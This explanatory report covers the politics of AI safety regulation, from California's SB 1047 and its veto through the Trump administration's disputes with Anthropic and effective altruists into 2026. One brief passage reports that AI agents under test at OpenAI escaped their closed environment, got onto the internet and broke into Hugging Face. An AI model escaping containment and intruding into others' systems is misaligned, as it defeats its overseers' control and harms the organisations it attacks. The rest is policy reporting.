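Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most respected researchers in AI, also backed the bill. Former OpenAI employees supported it in the *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers on SB1047* (2024), warning that AI companies might create systems capable of unprecedented cyberattacks. SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, backed the bill too, although its main worry was AI copying actors' voices and taking their work. On 26 August Elon Musk wrote that California should probably pass the bill, which would have applied to his own company, xAI, if it trained a large enough model. His support was awkward for opponents who had portrayed the bill as a Democratic attack on technology.

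The bill's opponents were richer and better connected than its supporters. They included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the start-up incubator Y Combinator and its chief executive, Garry Tan, and the companies Meta, Google and OpenAI. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, asked whether the bill would "spell the end of the Californian technology industry", as Lovely (2024) reported in The Nation. Fei-Fei Li, a prominent Stanford computer scientist, wrote against it in Fortune. Several California Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, Ro Khanna and Zoe Lofgren, also opposed it, which was unusual for a state bill. Lofgren had asked for more money for the US AI Safety Institute that February, so her opposition was hardly a rejection of AI safety itself.

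OpenAI opposed the bill, arguing that the federal government should regulate frontier models. A year earlier, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had asked Congress for a licensing requirement, which the state bill did not include. Opposition from OpenAI, Google and Meta also made it harder to argue that the largest companies had designed the bill to suppress competition.

In a letter of 23 July, Anthropic declined to support the bill unless Wiener amended it. It wanted the state to focus on punishing companies after a catastrophe rather than enforcing detailed rules beforehand, and it wanted the Frontier Model Division removed from the bill. Wiener accepted several of its proposals. On 21 August Dario Amodei wrote to Newsom that the new version's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though Anthropic was not certain and still had concerns. Supporters often called the letter an endorsement,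 which slightly overstates it.

### Objections to the text

Dean Ball, a researcher at George Mason University's Mercatus Center and one of the bill's most detailed critics, predicted "the gradual death of frontier open-source AI" in *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047*. A company that publishes a model, unlike one that sells access to it, can't monitor how people use it or cut them off. Under the bill, if someone removed a published model's safeguards and used it to commit a serious crime, the company that published it might have to prove in court that it had been careful. Meta, which published its Llama models, would have had good reason to hesitate before publishing more.

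Supporters agreed with opponents that a company can't take back a model it has published, but concluded that it should therefore find out beforehand whether the model could help someone kill thousands of people. A company that had tested carefully and found no such ability could still publish. The two sides therefore disagreed partly about whether tests could reliably detect this ability, and in 2024 the methods were immature.

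Critics also thought that developers should not be liable for other people's crimes. Californians can already sue a company whose negligence injures them, but the bill gave the attorney general new powers to enforce this liability and a published safety plan to use as evidence. After the August changes, Ball conceded in Hyperdimensional's *SB 1047 is Amended* that the bill would be among the lightest ways to deal with these harms if they were foreseeable. He did not think they were, and argued that policy "should react to known facts", not predictions. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) likewise called the requirements premature and said they would duplicate federal work. But if a legislature waits for proof of a catastrophic risk, a catastrophe may happen before it acts.

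Many opponents would have preferred to regulate uses of AI instead of the models themselves. If a hospital uses a chatbot to diagnose patients, the state can set rules for the hospital whichever model it has chosen. This works for organisations that obey the law, but Alexander replied that a rule about use would not restrain terrorists who adapted an open model to plan an attack. A state could regulate both, since regulating uses suits problems such as biased hiring software, while the case for regulating models rests on deliberate misuse and loss of control.

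### Claims about prison, kill switches and companies leaving

Wiener accused Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz of spreading the claim that developers could go to prison for failing to foresee how others would misuse their models. The claim had a small basis in fact. Until August the bill required companies to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury, according to a summary by Plural, a site that tracks bills. Because perjury requires a deliberate falsehood, an executive who lied to the state could have faced prosecution, but not one who tested honestly and missed a danger. After 15 August the bill created no criminal penalties, though existing laws against giving false documents to the state still applied.

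Li warned that a "kill switch" would effectively destroy the open-source AI community, because nobody would build on a model that its developer might have to switch off. The Assembly committee had already explained that developers had to be able to shut down only the models they controlled, not copies on other people's computers, but its summary of the bill's shutdown definition omitted that limit for the original model. The final text included the limit, so Li's claim was wrong by the time Newsom decided on the bill.

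Other opponents warned that companies would leave California. Moving would not have helped them much, because Wiener meant the bill to apply to companies doing business in the state, wherever they were based, as Ball pointed out. To escape the bill, a developer would have had to give up its Californian customers. Researchers at leading AI companies told The American Prospect that talk of an exodus was nonsense.

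### Attacks on the sponsors

Ball wrote in Pirate Wires, a technology publication hostile to SB 1047, that CAIS had drafted the bill "in all but name". He called CAIS "Effective Altruism-based" and noted that it had received nearly $10 million from Open Philanthropy. He argued that "doomers" had dominated early AI policy because they were the only people who turned up, and that they wanted control of AI for themselves and their friends. The Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 passes amidst growing chorus of opposition* did not name the movement, but it also mocked its fears by comparing the bill to Blade Runner and The Terminator.

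The funding was real and public. CAIS had clearly helped to write the bill, as sponsors routinely do in California, although Calvin said that "Wiener and his staff made the final call" on what it included. Ball had a better argument when he pointed out that CAIS had earlier proposed strict rules for models above 10²³ operations, a thousandth of the bill's threshold. Given that proposal, it was reasonable to suspect that the sponsors would later seek stricter rules, although lowering the $100 million threshold would have required another act of the legislature.

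Ball's evidence that effective altruists had long influenced Wiener himself was weaker. Open Philanthropy had given about $5 million to groups that campaign for more housing, including $500,000 to California YIMBY, which sponsored one of Wiener's housing bills. The grants show that Open Philanthropy and Wiener had a common ally on housing, but they do not explain his views on AI. According to the New York Times, those views took shape at discussion evenings in San Francisco attended by young researchers, entrepreneurs and activists.

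In July, Pirate Wires reported that Dan Hendrycks, the director of CAIS, had co-founded Gray Swan, a company that had just launched tools for testing and protecting AI models. Hendrycks was promoting SB 1047, which could have created customers for Gray Swan by requiring developers to test their models and hire auditors. He replied that the audits would be like an accountant's, checking whether companies had done what they promised, and that Gray Swan did not plan to offer them. Pirate Wires answered that developers might still buy Gray Swan's tools to meet the bill's other requirements.

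Gray Swan (2024) announced on 25 July that it took no position on the bill and would never become a compliance auditor. It added that Hendrycks would give up his entire stake and stay on as an unpaid adviser. Fortune (2024) reported the same promise. Alexander put the value of the stake at about $20 million and thought the episode proved that Hendrycks was incorruptible. Hendrycks did have a conflict of interest and should have dealt with it before campaigning for the bill, but few lobbyists give up so much to remove one.

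Some opponents had conflicts of their own. Li had founded a start-up, worth $1 billion, with money from Andreessen Horowitz. She did not mention this in her Fortune article, and neither did the members of Congress who cited her, according to a report that Alexander quoted. The financial interests of Li and Hendrycks don't prove that her argument about open models was wrong or that the bill was bad.

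### Why the polls disagreed

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), which favours regulation, ran most of the polls. The question in AIPI's July poll, *SB 1047 Survey* (2024), described safety tests and liability for companies that caused catastrophic harm after failing to take "appropriate precautions". It then presented supporters' warnings about cyberattacks and biological weapons, and opponents' warnings about fearmongering, red tape and companies leaving the state. AIPI's *California Voters, Including Tech Workers, Strongly Support AI Regulation Bill SB1047* reported even higher support among people in the technology industry, 64% to 17%.

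The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, released its own poll in August. In its question, the Chamber told voters that a new state agency would decide how companies could develop AI, that small start-ups might have to pay tens of millions of dollars in fines, and that "burdensome regulations like SB 1047" might drive away jobs. It gave no argument in favour of the bill. Wiener called the question the most manipulative he had ever seen. A Democratic strategist unconnected to the bill told The American Prospect it was surprising that only 46% of respondents had opposed it after such a question.

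AIPI then wrote a poll jointly with Ball, which it published as AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*.

| Poll of Californian voters | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| AIPI, July | 59% | 20% |
| AIPI, on the bill as written before Anthropic's proposed changes | 65% | 25% |
| California Chamber of Commerce, August | 28% | 46% |
| AIPI and Ball | 62% | 25% |

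Most people asked about an obscure state bill have to base their opinion on the wording of the question. The Chamber described a bill that would fine small start-ups, but the real one covered only developers that spent over $100 million on training a model or over $10 million on fine-tuning one. The joint poll is the best evidence because a critic helped to write it, and its result was close to AIPI's own. One finding in the Chamber's poll did favour the bill's more moderate opponents, as 51% of respondents thought the federal government was the best place to make AI policy and only 25% chose the states.

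Voters may have told pollsters they supported the bill without caring much about it, and they could soon forget it. Newsom could therefore veto a popular bill with little political risk, whereas some of the people lobbying him would remember his decision for years.

### The votes and the veto

The Senate first passed the bill in May, 32–1. The Assembly passed the amended version on 28 August, and the Senate agreed to it the next day. Alexander gave the votes as 49–15 in the Assembly and 29–9 in the Senate. FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* listed 48 Assembly members in favour, and BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047* gave the Senate vote as 30–9. By any of these counts, the bill had enough support in the Senate to override a veto but was five or six votes short in the Assembly. California's legislature had not overridden a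 governor in more than forty years.

On 17 September Newsom said publicly that he was worried about the bill's "outsized impact", according to the law firm Covington & Burling. Twelve days later, in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) gave three main reasons for his veto. He argued that the bill regulated models based on their size and cost, though smaller, specialised models might prove equally dangerous. It could therefore give the public "a false sense of security". It also ignored how people used a model, applying strict standards to a large system even when it did something basic.

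Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he accepted that the state might need its own law if Congress did nothing. But he wanted that law to rest on "empirical evidence and science". He pointed out that he had signed more than a dozen other AI bills in the previous 30 days.

TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill* reported Wiener's complaint that these criticisms contradicted one another. Alexander said, more rudely, that he knew of nobody who opposed the bill for being too lenient on small models, since its critics had spent months demanding that it exempt them. Newsom's point about uses was more coherent, and Ball and others did hold that view. But if Newsom believed that small models were equally dangerous, he would have had reason to ask for a broader bill, and he did not propose one. Instead, he appointed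 a group of experts, including Li, to advise on rules for AI.

Alexander's sources suspected that Newsom's donors had swayed him. The investor Ron Conway had given $200,000 to help Newsom survive a recall election in 2021 and had lobbied against SB 1047. Tan and Reid Hoffman, the LinkedIn co-founder and former OpenAI director, also had influence and opposed the bill. This explanation is plausible, but it rests only on the match between Newsom's decision and these opponents' interests, and on the opinions of people who had just lost the fight over the bill.

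### Did the link to effective altruism sink the bill?

Critics had publicised the sponsors' ties to EA by July, but large majorities in both houses still voted for the bill in August, so the link evidently deterred few legislators. Newsom's veto message never mentioned EA and endorsed the general aim of preventing a catastrophe. The CalChamber (2024) statement thanking him called efforts to promote AI safety "critical", even though the Chamber had fought hard against the bill. Opponents would not have praised the cause in this way if its name had become toxic.

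The label probably mattered more within the technology industry. Investors and founders who had blamed EA for the crisis at OpenAI now heard that the same movement had written a bill against them. That may have made them more willing to believe the claims about prison and to lobby. In the lobbying that reached Newsom, they warned about jobs and innovation. No public evidence shows how much of this opposition would have existed without the label. Meta had commercial reasons to oppose the bill whoever had written it, and many start-up founders sincerely feared losing access to open models.

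Newsom's later actions also suggest the link was not decisive. In 2025 he signed SB 53, a narrower AI safety law that Wiener had written with some of the same allies. The veto denied AI safety groups the law they wanted, but they had shown they could get a bill through a legislature over the opposition of Google, Meta and OpenAI.

### What the participants concluded

Alexander thought his side had lost because people like Conway had spent decades building political influence, while AI safety groups were new to politics and cared about too many other things to join fights over recalls. He found some encouragement on the left. The socialist magazine Jacobin had presented the dispute as "capitalism versus humanity", with the bill's supporters on the side of humanity. Nathan Robinson, editor of the left-wing magazine Current Affairs, wrote that using AI had changed his mind about whether warnings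 about it were hype. Alexander suggested that socialists had once taken AI safety advocates for stooges of the technology companies, and that a public fight with those companies had helped change this.

Some supporters of SB 1047 wanted to build on the effort. Rob Wiblin, a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, asked whether people worried about existential risk should join a "popular front" with unions, actors and campaigners against disinformation to push for one large AI bill. Others warned the industry that any later law would be stricter than the one it had just rejected.

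Ball, who had called AI safety advocates "doomers" that summer, urged them not to ally with unions. He now described their movement as broadly in favour of science and technology, and feared that such an alliance would turn it into a general campaign against AI. He proposed splitting SB 1047 into smaller bills on audits, whistleblowers and transparency, and thought the two sides could agree on at least one of them.

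## The Trump administration and AI safety advocates, January 2025 to August 2026

When Donald Trump returned to the presidency in January 2025, technology industry opponents of AI safety laws gained allies in the White House. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who wanted little or no regulation, became its "AI and crypto czar". Sriram Krishnan, another leading adviser, had been a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, which had fought SB 1047. On his first day in office, Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI.

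Vice President JD Vance explained the new approach at an international summit in Paris on 11 February. He said he had come to discuss "AI opportunity" and that the future would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety" (The Washington Times, 2025). He also suggested that companies asking for regulation might be trying to crush future competitors. He added that this did not mean all safety concerns should "go out the window" (Hodges, 2025, *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*). Vance was criticising an attitude to risk rather than particular donors, whom Sacks later blamed.

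### Sacks's "Doomer Industrial Complex"

In November 2025 Sacks claimed on X that Americans distrusted AI because of "propaganda money" from effective altruist billionaires. According to *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025), Sacks called their network the "Doomer Industrial Complex" and put its spending at $1 billion. He relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who had mapped hundreds of groups that favour strict regulation of advanced AI or a halt to its development.

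The funding is the best-supported part of his claim. Weiss-Blatt traced more than $1 billion to a few donors, including Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn, Vitalik Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried. Open Philanthropy gave by far the most. Its grants are public, and a total of that size is plausible. But the figure covers efforts to study or reduce existential risk, including technical research, so only part of it went to advocacy. Bankman-Fried's inclusion also needs qualifying, because his fund had closed three years earlier and most of the money FTX put into AI was an investment in Anthropic.

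The evidence of coordination is weaker. Weiss-Blatt concluded that the network was "a top down one", not a grassroots movement. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about EA, told Roytburg that it was "more fragmented and less sinister" than that. The map includes university laboratories, non-profits and blogs that use similar language, but that may be because they read one another. The grants show that these groups have a common source of money, but not that anyone told them what to say. Some recipients wanted to pause AI development, while others did research at the companies developing it. Relying on one large funder can still make organisations cautious about disagreeing with it, as Luke Kemp complained from within the field in 2021.

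Sacks had the least support for his claim that donors had manufactured public distrust. He cited polling in which 83% of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States. The two countries differ in too many ways for this gap to show the effect of EA donations. Better evidence would be a rise in distrust after the campaigns began, or more distrust in America than in similar countries where the donors had spent little. Adelstein also pointed out that most people worry about cheating, bias and losing their jobs, not the catastrophes these donors are trying to prevent.

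### The accusation of regulatory capture

A month earlier Sacks had made a narrower accusation against Anthropic. Its co-founder Jack Clark had published an essay calling AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine" (quoted in Quartz's *Tensions are brewing between Anthropic and the White House over AI*). Sacks replied that the company was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture happens when companies get the government to write or enforce rules for their benefit. Sacks also held Anthropic "principally responsible" for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting start-ups (quoted in Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

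Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). Dario Amodei stressed how much he had in common with Vance. Reid Hoffman, who had opposed SB 1047, also defended the company (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*).

Anthropic's conduct over SB 1047 does not fit the accusation well, since the company had asked for a less strict bill, and the final version spared most start-ups anyway. But Anthropic could benefit from safety rules, because it sells itself as the careful developer and its rivals might have to spend more to comply. Its leaders could have this commercial interest and also sincerely believe AI is dangerous.

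### Attacks on RAND and on limits to chip exports

In September 2025 Fox News revived the criticism of RAND's role in Biden's order. An anonymous former Defense Department official accused RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, of deliberately placing people with an "AI-doomerism worldview" in government and among its contractors. The main evidence was a 2017 speech in which Matheny told effective altruists that government jobs were "low-hanging fruit" and that even fairly junior officials could have "incredible influence".

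The speech shows that Matheny wanted effective altruists to work in government. The official called this infiltration, but Matheny had recommended it openly, and the article named no one he had improperly placed. RAND replied that Matheny valued a wide range of views and had played "no role" in drafting the order, though its researchers had given technical advice when policymakers asked.

Fox News also cited recent RAND warnings about AI, including one about people using chatbots as therapists and another that AI would "fundamentally reshape the economics of cybersecurity". Eight months later, the cybersecurity concern became the White House's reason for changing its policy.

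That autumn, the chipmaker Nvidia began calling Republicans' proposals the work of "doomers". Its main target was Senator Jim Banks's plan to give American buyers priority over Chinese ones for advanced AI chips. Nvidia stood to make up to $50 billion from AI chip sales to China over the following year. Its lobbyists told Republicans that the plan came from left-wing paranoia about AI, which surprised many of the plan's supporters in the party.

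Banks had a link to Open Philanthropy's money through his Horizon fellow. But he argued for the rule as a way to keep American technology from an adversary, which didn't depend on expecting AI to destroy humanity. He called it an "America First amendment" on the podcast of Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist. The Senate approved the rule in October, but Congress left it out of the final defence bill. Nvidia had strong commercial arguments and access to the White House, so the "doomer" label was at most one reason Congress dropped it.

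### The Pentagon and "defective altruism"

The most serious confrontation was with Anthropic. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February 2026, after months of negotiations, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products.

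Minutes later Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote on X that he was declaring Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a company the military could not safely rely on. He accused it of hiding behind "the sanctimonious rhetoric of 'effective altruism'" and said that the terms of its "defective altruism" would never outweigh the lives of American troops. Hegseth barred military contractors and suppliers from doing any business with Anthropic, and gave the company up to six months to hand its military work to another provider. *Pete Hegseth declares Anthropic a supply-chain risk* (Peacock, 2026), on the EA Forum, reproduces his post.

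The Washington Times (2026) reported that Anthropic was believed to be the first American company to receive this designation. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours. Senator Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee that funds the military, called Anthropic's two conditions "commonsense policies". Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations thought such a broad ban could only be an attempt to destroy the company. She noted that only hours later, the United States and Israel began bombing Iran with the help of Anthropic's tools.

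Hegseth presented Anthropic's conditions as effective altruist ideology, although the company's leaders had distanced themselves from the movement. Many people who know nothing about EA also oppose mass surveillance and weapons that choose their own targets. Some effective altruists were pleased. One commenter under Peacock's post had "never been more proud" to belong to the movement. Another called this virtue signalling and warned that EA had "a PR problem with basically half the American political spectrum". A third pointed out that Anthropic did not object to autonomous weapons in principle, only to using them before they were reliable.

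Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two laws. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the first law concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the second covers the risk that "any person" might sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product.

| | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington |
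|---|---|---|
| Law | The "adversary" law | The "any person" law |
| First ruling | 26 March: blocked the designation and Trump's order to agencies | 8 April: left the designation in force |
| Main ruling | 27 August: the designation was illegal | 25 September: the designation was legal, by two votes to one |
| Result | The broader ban stays blocked | The Pentagon can keep Anthropic out of its contracts |

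The courts disagreed about the government's motive. In California, Judge Rita Lin found that officials wanted to make an example of Anthropic for its "arrogance" in criticising them, according to Huamani's *Judge* (2026). Lin also noted that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with the company, which made little sense if it feared sabotage, Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported. The majority in Washington found "no causal connection" between Anthropic's public statements and the designation. These judges attributed the designation to the failed contract talks, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). They also held that the government did not have to prove malice; it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory update it.

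Failed talks would explain why the Pentagon stopped buying from Anthropic, but they explain less well why Hegseth tried to stop every military contractor from doing any business with it, or why he brought up effective altruism. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request in November. A Trump-aligned think tank supported the Pentagon by citing Anthropic's own warnings about the dangers of advanced AI (Foretek, 2026, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*). A developer that warns about its own technology can therefore give its opponents a reason to call it untrustworthy.

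### The turn of May 2026

While the Pentagon was trying to remove Anthropic, other officials wanted its newest model, Claude Mythos Preview. The model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that Anthropic gave only about 50 companies access. According to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, the security risk led the White House to oppose a plan to raise this to 120. The National Security Agency was already using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Microsoft's products.

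In early May the White House was considering an executive order under which the government would examine new models before their release. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said that developers should release models only "after they've been proven safe — just like an FDA drug" (Goldman, 2026, *Trump's AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did*). Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the government test models early. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), as the administration had renamed Biden's AI Safety Institute in June 2025, would run the tests. The administration gave national security as its reason for testing, although when the institute was renamed, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had complained that officials used national security as a cover for "censorship and regulations".

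Sacks had left his post earlier in the year for a seat on the president's council of science advisers, and Krishnan was preparing to leave. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent worried about what Mythos could do to the financial system. Susie Wiles, Trump's chief of staff, was receptive to his concerns and helped reopen contact with Anthropic, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center*. Neither Bessent nor Wiles had come to the issue through the AI safety movement.

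Sacks still had influence. Trump planned to sign the order on 21 May with technology executives beside him, but postponed the signing hours beforehand. Sacks, Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk had all spoken to him since the previous evening. A source told Axios that Trump "just hates regulation", that Sacks also hated the order, and that it was "just something doomers wanted". Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reported that Trump said he did not want to endanger America's lead over China. Musk had supported SB 1047 less than two years earlier, and what he told Trump is not publicly known.

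Trump signed a weaker version in private on 2 June. It shortened the proposed review from 90 days to 30, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. Developers could choose whether to take part, and the order expressly ruled out mandatory licensing, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) noted.

Ten days later the administration imposed something close to a licence on Anthropic. Lutnick used export controls to ban foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from using two of the company's newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic took both models down. In late June he let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, and Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) described the arrangement as part of an "ad hoc regulatory regime". He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June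 after talks with the company. DW reported that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. According to S&P Global (2026), a senior Commerce official later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the controls on Anthropic and that the law did not require a review.

### Humans First

Some of Trump's supporters wanted stricter rules than he did. On 18 May a campaign called Humans First published a letter asking him to have the government examine and approve the most powerful models before release. More than 60 Trump loyalists, including Bannon, signed it. Amy Kremer, who had helped organise the rally near the White House on 6 January 2021, led the campaign. She said that stories of chatbots manipulating children had drawn her to the issue.

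Humans First grew out of a project at the Center for AI Safety, whose lobbying arm had sponsored SB 1047, and its early funding came from Open Philanthropy, according to the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026). In March it held a meeting for people of all parties in a New York church hall. One organiser came from the Sunrise Movement, a left-wing climate group, and one of Bannon's associates represented Trump's supporters. A month later it relaunched as a group of "grassroots conservatives". Kremer said the left and right worked too differently for the original idea to succeed.

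Other Trump allies suspected astroturfing, in which wealthy interests disguise their campaign as a popular movement. Jordan Schachtel, a conservative publisher, compared the relaunch to changing "the wrapper on a product". The Bull Moose Project, another pro-Trump group, claimed that the EA movement had spent $5.9 billion over six years and had hired Republican lobbyists "to provide them cover". That total included other political causes and non-profit grants, so it does not show how much went to AI. Any advocacy group would find the complaint about lobbyists hard to avoid, because it would look partisan if it hired only Democrats and deceptive if it also hired Republicans.

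Kremer replied that Humans First had separated from the Center for AI Safety before she joined and had taken no money from Moskovitz. The Washington Examiner reported no evidence that EA donors were funding or directing the campaign under her leadership. Humans First did have an early connection to the center, but Bannon and his allies had their own reasons to distrust large technology companies. Kremer compared those companies' power over AI with their decision to remove Trump from social media, an argument few effective altruists would have made.

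### Did hostility keep the advocates' proposals out?

The backlash probably helped to keep AI safety advocates out of the Trump administration in 2025, though its effect is hard to separate from that of a general dislike of regulation. Trump would very likely have revoked Biden's executive order on AI regardless of who had advised on it. The attacks on EA gave Trump's officials another reason to dismiss warnings about AI, and they made Republicans who agreed with those warnings look like followers of a left-wing movement.

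A year later, despite the hostility, officials who had ignored predictions about future systems came to support testing models before release when an existing model threatened computer networks. According to Goldman, they justified testing mainly by immediate risks to national security and emphasized existential danger less than the Biden administration had. AI safety advocates had asked for such tests for years, but Bessent could support testing to protect the banks without accepting the advocates' other beliefs.

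People with ties to the advocates fared worse than the advocates' ideas did. Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic, lost his job as the new head of CAISI after a few days. Anonymous officials said nobody had told them of his appointment, so his work at Anthropic may not have been the only reason. His replacement, Chris Fall, had served in Trump's first administration. In 2024, by contrast, Paul Christiano joined the same institute despite reported objections to his links with EA.

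The policy was also weaker than the one Trump had scrapped, since it only invited developers to cooperate, while Biden had required reports on the largest models. Sacks's intervention delayed the order and probably helped weaken it. The export controls were much harsher, but they depended on Lutnick's discretion, and advocates had generally wanted published rules that applied to every leading developer. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, feared that evaluations would become "another political tool that the administration wants to own and wield".

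By then, some conservative think tanks also supported government testing. The America First Policy Institute complained in 2026 that CAISI had less money than similar institutes abroad.

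## The campaign against effective altruism since September 2026

Until the summer of 2026, Trump's officials mostly attacked Anthropic and mentioned effective altruism in passing. In September they began attacking the movement by name, after a security failure at OpenAI and a resignation at Anthropic had brought warnings about AI to a much larger audience.

### From Hugging Face to the "hoax" remarks

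On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped their closed test environment, got onto the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two days later Ted Lieu, a Democrat in the House of Representatives, cited the breach when he introduced an AI Kill Switch Act. The same day, according to The Stanford Review, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced an amended version of another AI bill, the FRONTIER Act. On 28 July about 1,300 employees of the leading American AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the government to slow the automation of AI development.

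Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. He had spent three years there and at OpenAI working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of data. *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (Duncan, 2026) quotes his farewell post on X, in which he warned that AI's own developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade is out. The post drew more than 170 million views. Soon afterwards, two safety researchers at Google DeepMind, Bilal Chughtai and Josh Engels, announced that they had left too.

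On 12 September Dario Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", urging AI companies to slow down together so that safety work could keep up. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind broadly agreed with him.

On 14 September, Trump said the only regulation AI needed was a "strong and smart president". Hours later he phoned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who was on stage at an event run by the podcast that David Sacks co-hosted. "The robots will not be taking over," Trump told the audience. "The whole thing is a hoax." On his social network, Truth Social, he compared fears about AI to the claims of Russian election interference and to his own impeachments, The Free Press Journal reported.

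Others connected the warnings to effective altruism. *The Dangerous Ideology Behind the AI Warnings* (Sankar, 2026), an essay published in The Free Press on the day of Trump's phone call, called EA "the unseen force driving AI safety discourse". Shyam Sankar is chief technology officer of Palantir, a data company that works for the US military. By the next day the Pentagon had posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X, over a picture of Trump saluting. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian", according to *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026). On 17 September, *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) described an organised effort to cast effective altruists as the enemy. Press coverage that month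 also quoted Pete Hegseth's attack on the movement's "sanctimonious rhetoric", from his dispute with Anthropic in February.

### The memo

*Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reported on 24 September that a memo about effective altruism was circulating inside the White House. A political adviser to Trump who did not work for the White House wrote it, so later descriptions of it as "a White House memo" make it sound more official than it was. The memo's title presented it as opposition research, the material that campaigns collect to damage an opponent.

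The adviser wrote that EA had "built the AI-doom pipeline" and put "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families, future hypothetical people over the living". The memo named Amodei and his sister Daniela among the people who built the movement's network, and called their family and professional ties "the Anthropic knot". It also listed abortion, veganism and civil rights for "digital minds", but did not connect any of them to Amodei.

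Sources told Curi and Caputo that Trump's allies considered Amodei an easy target in an election season because of his politics and his focus on safety. Months earlier, White House officials had advised against a meeting between him and the president. One of them said that "Dario's a little too weird" for Trump.

But the administration was divided over AI itself. *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted in the Hindustan Times, described almost daily meetings at which Susie Wiles, Scott Bessent and other officials discussed possible safeguards. Sacks, Huang and Mark Zuckerberg urged Trump to leave the industry alone. Some officials had privately looked into whether Sacks could profit from blocking regulation, since his firm owned stakes in many AI start-ups. Sankar and Huang also worked for companies that sell AI products. Several of the opponents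 who accused effective altruists of hiding self-interest behind principle had more money at stake than most of the people they accused.

### What was old and what was new

Much of the campaign's material came from earlier disputes. Sankar used Sam Bankman-Fried as a warning that talk of protecting humanity can hide selfish motives, and the memo mentioned him too. Sacks brought back the term "Doomer Industrial Complex" from the previous year. The charge that EA is a cult, also an old one, appeared in the memo, in Dossier's *What Is Effective Altruism*, and in the New York Post, which called the movement a "wacky cult". Émile Torres, the left-wing co-author of the TESCREAL paper, had published a long version of the charge in December 2025 and returned to it in September 2026.

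Torres (2026) also raised a newer worry in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, warning that Anthropic's coming sale of shares to the public would bring EA billions of dollars. Pirate Wires (2026) had estimated in August that share sales by the AI giants could free well over $100 billion that employees and others had pledged to philanthropy. That would be about 80 times the $1.25 billion that six grantmakers close to EA gave away in 2025, according to Compact. Not all of it would go to EA causes, but even a tenth would change the movement's finances.

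Conservative writers had spent at least a year developing the attacks on EA as unpatriotic, irreligious and more concerned with animals than people. Erwin's *‘Effective Altruists’ Want China To Win The AI Race* (2025) compared the movement to hippies who wanted America to destroy its own nuclear weapons. The main change was that government officials and their allies now made some of these attacks.

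**Nationalism.** Effective altruists think a foreigner's life matters as much as an American's, and this affects where they donate. It has little to do with whether to slow AI down, because a catastrophe that killed everyone would kill Americans too. The stronger nationalist argument is that if America slows down alone, China may overtake it. But people who agree about China can still disagree about slowing down. WVIA's *The AI safety debate is confusing* reports that Steve Bannon wanted to slow AI development and cut China off from American AI technology. Neither he nor Bernie Sanders, the socialist senator with whom he shared a platform that September, is an effective altruist. Sanders wanted an immediate pause and a treaty with China.

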